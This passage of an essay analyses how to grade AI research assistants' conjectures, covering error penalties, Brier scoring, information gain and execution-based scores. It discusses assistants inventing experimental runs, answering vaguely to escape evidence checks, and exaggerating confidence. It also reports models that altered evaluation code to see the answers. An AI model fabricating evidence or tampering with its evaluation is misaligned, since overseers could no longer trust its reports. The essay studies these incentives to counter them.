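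Researchers disagree about how harshly to treat invented references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites an official statement from ACL, a leading organisation in language processing, on rejecting papers without review if they contain such references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 such papers at ACL's own conferences and argues against immediate penalties, because authors can make these errors unintentionally. That is a good reason to be lenient with people, but it matters less for an assistant's reward, which is meant to shape behaviour rather than assign blame. Still, the evaluator should let the assistant correct slips before scoring, since most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were real numbers in the wrong place.

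Denying credit to an assistant caught inventing results may not be enough to deter it. Suppose an honest conjecture earns 3 points, and the same conjecture with invented experimental runs earns 12 if nobody notices and nothing if the evaluator catches it. The assistant scores higher on average by inventing the runs unless the evaluator catches more than three quarters of such cases, since at exactly three quarters both choices average 3 points. If the evaluator also deducts 12 points for each invention it catches, catching more than 37.5 per cent is enough.

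An assistant could also avoid the check by describing everything vaguely or calling its results conjectures. To limit this, the evaluator can give credit for evidence only when the assistant names the run or source that contains it.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

An assistant that doesn't know a fact should admit it, but most tests of language models discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined grade answers this way.

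They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if the probability that the answer is correct, p, is greater than the confidence threshold, t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, for example, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be correct.

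In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 4,326 factual questions, with and without a stated penalty for errors. They also tested a precaution in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under right-or-wrong grading, the precaution lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have dropped it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the precaution raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

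This penalty suits facts, but a high threshold would stop the assistant from offering useful long shots. The table shows the expected scores for a fact the assistant is 90 per cent sure of, the mould explanation at 10 per cent, and the tube explanation at the biochemist's prior of 2 per cent.

| Threshold | Cost of an error | Fact at 90% | Mould at 10% | Tubes at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
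| 50% | 1 | 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.96 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.60 | −2.60 | −2.92 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | −8.00 | −8.80 |

At a threshold of 75 per cent, the assistant scores best by mentioning neither mould nor tubes, so the laboratory never hears of the explanation that turns out to be true. Lowering the threshold below 2 per cent would let the assistant mention the tubes, but wild guesses about facts would then carry almost no penalty. Kalai and colleagues designed the penalty for factual questions, and they acknowledge that it does not handle phrases such as "I would guess". An evaluator can keep the penalty for statements of fact and grade conjectures differently.

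### Grading conjectures by their probabilities

The assistant can state how likely each conjecture is, and the evaluator can grade that number once a test has settled the matter. Under the Brier rule, which dates from 1950, the cost is

(q − x)²

where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. A false conjecture costs 0.01 if the assistant stated it at 10 per cent and 0.81 if it stated it at 90 per cent. Being wrong about a long shot is therefore cheap, provided the assistant presents it as a long shot.

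The Brier rule is strictly proper, which means that forecasters can get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the formal definition. If the assistant believes p but states q, its expected cost is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The assistant controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. If it believes the mould explanation has a 10 per cent chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.09 for reporting 10 per cent, 0.25 for reporting 50 per cent and 0.73 for reporting 90 per cent.

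Proper scoring is closely related to the penalty for errors. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging a threshold-based reward over a range of thresholds produces a proper scoring rule. If every threshold counts equally, the reward is x − (q − x)², where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the model's stated confidence, and (q − x)² is the Brier penalty. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained models with a reward of this form, and both accuracy and calibration improved.

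However, an honest assistant's expected score under that reward is p², which is 0.81 for an idea with a 90 per cent chance of being right and only 0.01 for one with a 10 per cent chance. This is useful when a question has one right answer, but it would steer a research assistant towards safe ideas. The plain Brier penalty has a similar weakness, because an assistant can keep it close to zero by making trivial claims with 99 per cent confidence.

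Comparing the assistant with a reference forecast, such as the laboratory's own, avoids both problems. If the reference probability is r, the assistant's gain is

(r − x)² − (q − x)²

The assistant cannot change the first term, so it still does best by being honest. If its beliefs are well calibrated, its expected gain is (p − r)². This is never negative, so the assistant is not penalized on average for mentioning an unlikely idea. The expected gain is zero for a trivial claim that the laboratory already rates correctly. Suppose the laboratory gives the tube explanation a probability of 2 per cent, and the assistant raises this to 25 per cent after a positive test. If the explanation is true, the assistant gains 0.98² − 0.75², or about 0.40. As with excess truth, a poorly informed reference would lead the evaluation to credit ordinary knowledge as insight.

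Proper scoring has had some success in biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built 96,000 training hypotheses from published data on drugs, genes and inherited traits. A model reads up to 16 related results and states the probability that a hypothesis is true. Half the hypotheses are true, and always answering 50 per cent gives a penalty of 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not significantly improve on that penalty, although both usually ranked true hypotheses above false ones. An open model trained with proper scoring rules did better in all three fields, and its best version had an average penalty of 0.177.

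When Igoe and colleagues trained a version on two fields and tested it on the third, it remained well calibrated but lost much of its ability to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses in every field were true. The share of bold research ideas that are true would be much lower and harder to know in advance.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that training improved forecasts, lowering Brier scores from about 0.25 to between 0.16 and 0.21. Without such training, people may still provide better reference forecasts than models. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark of experiments in the natural sciences, found that human experts were well calibrated and that the models it tested were badly calibrated.

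A proper scoring rule can still reward overconfidence if only the top scorer wins. Witkowski and colleagues imagine two forecasters who give an event probabilities of 80 and 90 per cent. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which they consider 20 per cent likely. If the first forecaster claims 95 per cent instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they consider 80 per cent likely. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring assistant creates the same incentive to exaggerate. Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which a better score improves the chance of winning. The lottery almost always selects the best forecaster when it covers many independent events.

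Hedging is less of a threat, since answering 50 per cent to everything incurs a penalty of 0.25 each time. An assistant might do better by making claims too vague for anyone to settle. The evaluator can prevent this by crediting a conjecture only if the assistant states in advance which result would count against it.

### Crediting the proposed test

A well-calibrated 10 per cent conjecture may still be a waste of time. The evaluator also needs to ask whether the proposed experiment can separate the idea from its rivals, and whether a failure would teach the laboratory anything. The standard measure, which *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) takes from a 1956 paper by Lindley, is

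expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the test

The uncertainty of a claim with probability p, in bits, is −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p). At 10 per cent, the mould explanation has 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A perfect test would remove all of it, whatever the result. A test that never gave a false alarm but missed the effect of mould half the time would remove only 0.19 bits on average, because a negative result would leave the laboratory unsure.

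Null results therefore deserve credit only if the experiment could have found the effect. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that finding no significant difference is not the same as showing that two things are equivalent. In the filtered-air test, the laboratory could add mould spores to a few samples. If those samples do not lose activity faster than the others, either mould is harmless or the measurement is too crude to tell. The laboratory would need to find out which before crediting the result.

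Calculating the expected information gain of each experiment can work better than asking a model to pick one. Igoe and colleagues gave several systems 16 possible experiments for each hypothesis and measured how much the first choice reduced uncertainty. Random choice gained 0.023 bits, and the best model that simply named an experiment gained 0.062. A system that simulated possible results and calculated the expected gain from each experiment gained 0.155. The well-calibrated model did no better than the others when it named an experiment without this calculation, so calibration helped only when combined with it.

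If a judge awards marks for a written plan, an assistant can earn them without designing a better test. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave models 20 possible mechanisms for a simulated chemical reaction and up to five experiments to identify the right one. In one case, two models had narrowed the list to the same few mechanisms. One model proposed running the reaction with very little starting material, which should slow one mechanism but not two of the others. The other proposed adding more of the product, which had little to do with the difference the experiment was meant to test.

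LLM judges gave the first plan higher marks, and across ten models the marks for experimental design had a correlation of 0.92 with success at identifying mechanisms. Kuroki and colleagues then explicitly told nine models to follow the steps the judges were scoring. The marks for predicting results went up in all nine, but accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, with no change clearly different from zero. The judges could not assess how informative each experiment turned out to be. An evaluator can measure this by having the assistant record what each rival explanation predicts, then checking how well the actual result distinguished between them.

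Information gain can also reward easy tests of unimportant questions. A claim about the colour of the storeroom door, held at 50 per cent, has one bit of uncertainty, while the tube explanation at 2 per cent has only 0.14 bits. The evaluator should therefore count only information about why the enzyme loses activity, and weight it by how useful the answer would be to the laboratory. An assistant might also exaggerate its uncertainty to make a test look more informative, but the Brier rule would penalise that.

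### Crediting what the idea leads to

In their work on execution-grounded research, Si and colleagues tested ideas on two problems in training language models. Their automated system worked as follows.

1. A model writes a batch of ideas in ordinary language.
2. A coding model drafts ten versions of the code for each idea and gets up to two chances to repair a version that does not fit the existing program.
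3. The system runs the first version that fits and records the result.
4. The result becomes the idea's score. This is accuracy for the mathematics task and 1 divided by the prediction error for the other. An idea that fails to run scores zero.

During early development, models cheated several times by changing the program so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. To prevent this, Si and colleagues locked the evaluation settings and made the program predict one word at a time. For the mathematics task, they put the evaluation code where the coding model could not change it.

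One use of the scores was an evolutionary search, in which models combined the ideas that had beaten the starting point and also proposed ideas unlike the earlier ones. This search produced the gains on both tasks within ten rounds. With GPT-5 on the language task, it also did better than generating the same number of ideas independently and keeping the best.

Reinforcement learning was less successful. Si and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on the scores. In the mathematics task, the average accuracy of its ideas rose from 25.3 to 34.3 per cent over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round did not steadily improve. In the language task, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the first 128 ideas and 119 of 128 by the end. Ideas that the model had reasoned about at length more often failed to run and scored zero, which probably taught it to prefer simple ones. Penalising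 similar ideas brought no clear gain in early trials.

*REI* (2026) describes the same problem in research on recommender systems. Some methods improve the measured result quickly, while others may need several rounds of work to show their value, so a reward for immediate gains favours the quick methods.

An idea can also score zero because the system carrying it out fails to write working code. In the mathematics task, 84 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42 per cent ran when GPT-5 wrote it. An evaluator should record ideas that fail this way as untested instead of wrong. Si and colleagues did not check whether the best ideas would work in larger models or on other data, so a high score might reflect only the conditions of one test.

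Judging an idea only by executing it still gives no credit to one that fails but leads to a better idea. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a coding system that offers a model for giving such credit, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which keeps a family tree of agents that modify their own code. It judges an agent's potential by the combined performance of all its descendants and uses this to decide which agents to develop further. A mediocre agent with excellent descendants can therefore rank above a better one whose descendants have stopped improving, much as Nolan would value a false theory for its successors.

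It is harder to trace which ideas led to which in science than in the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which records which agent produced which. A laboratory might have tried glass tubes even if nobody had mentioned mould. The evaluator can use the laboratory's logs to see what prompted each experiment, but may still have to divide the credit by judgement.

Credit for later results favours fashionable topics, as HindSight's scores do, unless the evaluator adjusts for the effort that people spent on each idea. An assistant might also inflate an idea's record by proposing trivial follow-ups and approving them itself. To prevent this, the evaluator should count only results that someone else has confirmed. Such confirmation is rare so far. Ding and colleagues examined nine systems that run the whole research loop autonomously, and none of those built on language models had outside validation within the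 loop.

### Scoring a set of ideas

Several of these problems become easier if the evaluator scores a set of ideas together. Suppose an assistant proposes ten conjectures, each with a 10 per cent chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If they are ten versions of one conjecture, the chance is only 10 per cent. On average, one of the ten is true in both cases, so a score that counts true claims would rate the two sets equally.

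An evaluator could instead score a set of ideas by its best confirmed result, or by how much the laboratory learned from testing the whole set. A second version of the mould idea would then add almost nothing to the score. Scoring whole sets might also have discouraged Qwen3-30B from repeating its two safe ideas, although Si and colleagues did not train it that way. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures the diversity of whole sets of research proposals, because agents that have discussed a topic together do not produce independent ideas.

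An assistant could pad a set with ideas that only look different, such as mould, pollen and dust mites. A test under filtered air could not separate these three, because the filter would remove them all. To prevent this, the evaluator can count ideas as distinct only if they predict different results in some experiment that is practical to run. It can also limit the number of ideas or deduct points for each test, so that the assistant cannot improve its chances by listing more.

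The evidence check should still apply to each idea separately. Otherwise, nine honest conjectures could make up for one with invented runs.

### Grading the four answers

The table applies three schemes to the four answers about the enzyme. The novelty and truth scores are out of 10. In the combined scheme, the forecast mark is ten times the assistant's gain over the laboratory's forecast, and the marks for the test and for later results are out of 5. All the numbers are invented except those calculated from the others.

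| Answer | Novelty score | Truth score | Forecast | Test | Later results | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tubes | 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Mould | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Daylight | 8 | 0 | Forfeited | Forfeited | Forfeited | None |

Only the combined scheme puts the tubes answer first and also separates the mould answer from the daylight answer. The tubes answer gains 4 points for raising the laboratory's estimate of 2 per cent to 25 per cent. It also earns points for the comparison with glass, which the laboratory later confirms. The mould answer gains nothing as a forecast because the assistant and the laboratory both put it at 10 per cent. It earns 3 points for the filtered-air test and 2 because the failure of that test led the laboratory to try glass. The tubes answer scores at least as high as the mould answer on every part,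 and the mould answer at least as high as the heat answer, so changing the weights would not reverse their order.

The heat answer scores nothing because the laboratory already believed it and the assistant proposed no test. This would be unfair if the laboratory had wanted a reliable summary of what biochemists know, so the laboratory should grade requests for such summaries separately, with a penalty for errors. It should also keep a record of failed evidence checks. Otherwise, an assistant that states the obvious and one that makes up experiments could get the same total score.

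If the check missed the twelve invented runs, the daylight answer might at first look as good as the tubes answer. But suppose the assistant had given the daylight answer a 90 per cent chance of being right and the laboratory had given it 10 per cent. Once a real experiment showed that daylight was harmless, the assistant's forecast mark would be 10 × (0.01 − 0.81), or −8. The assistant would avoid this loss if the laboratory believed the invented runs and bought blinds without running the experiment.
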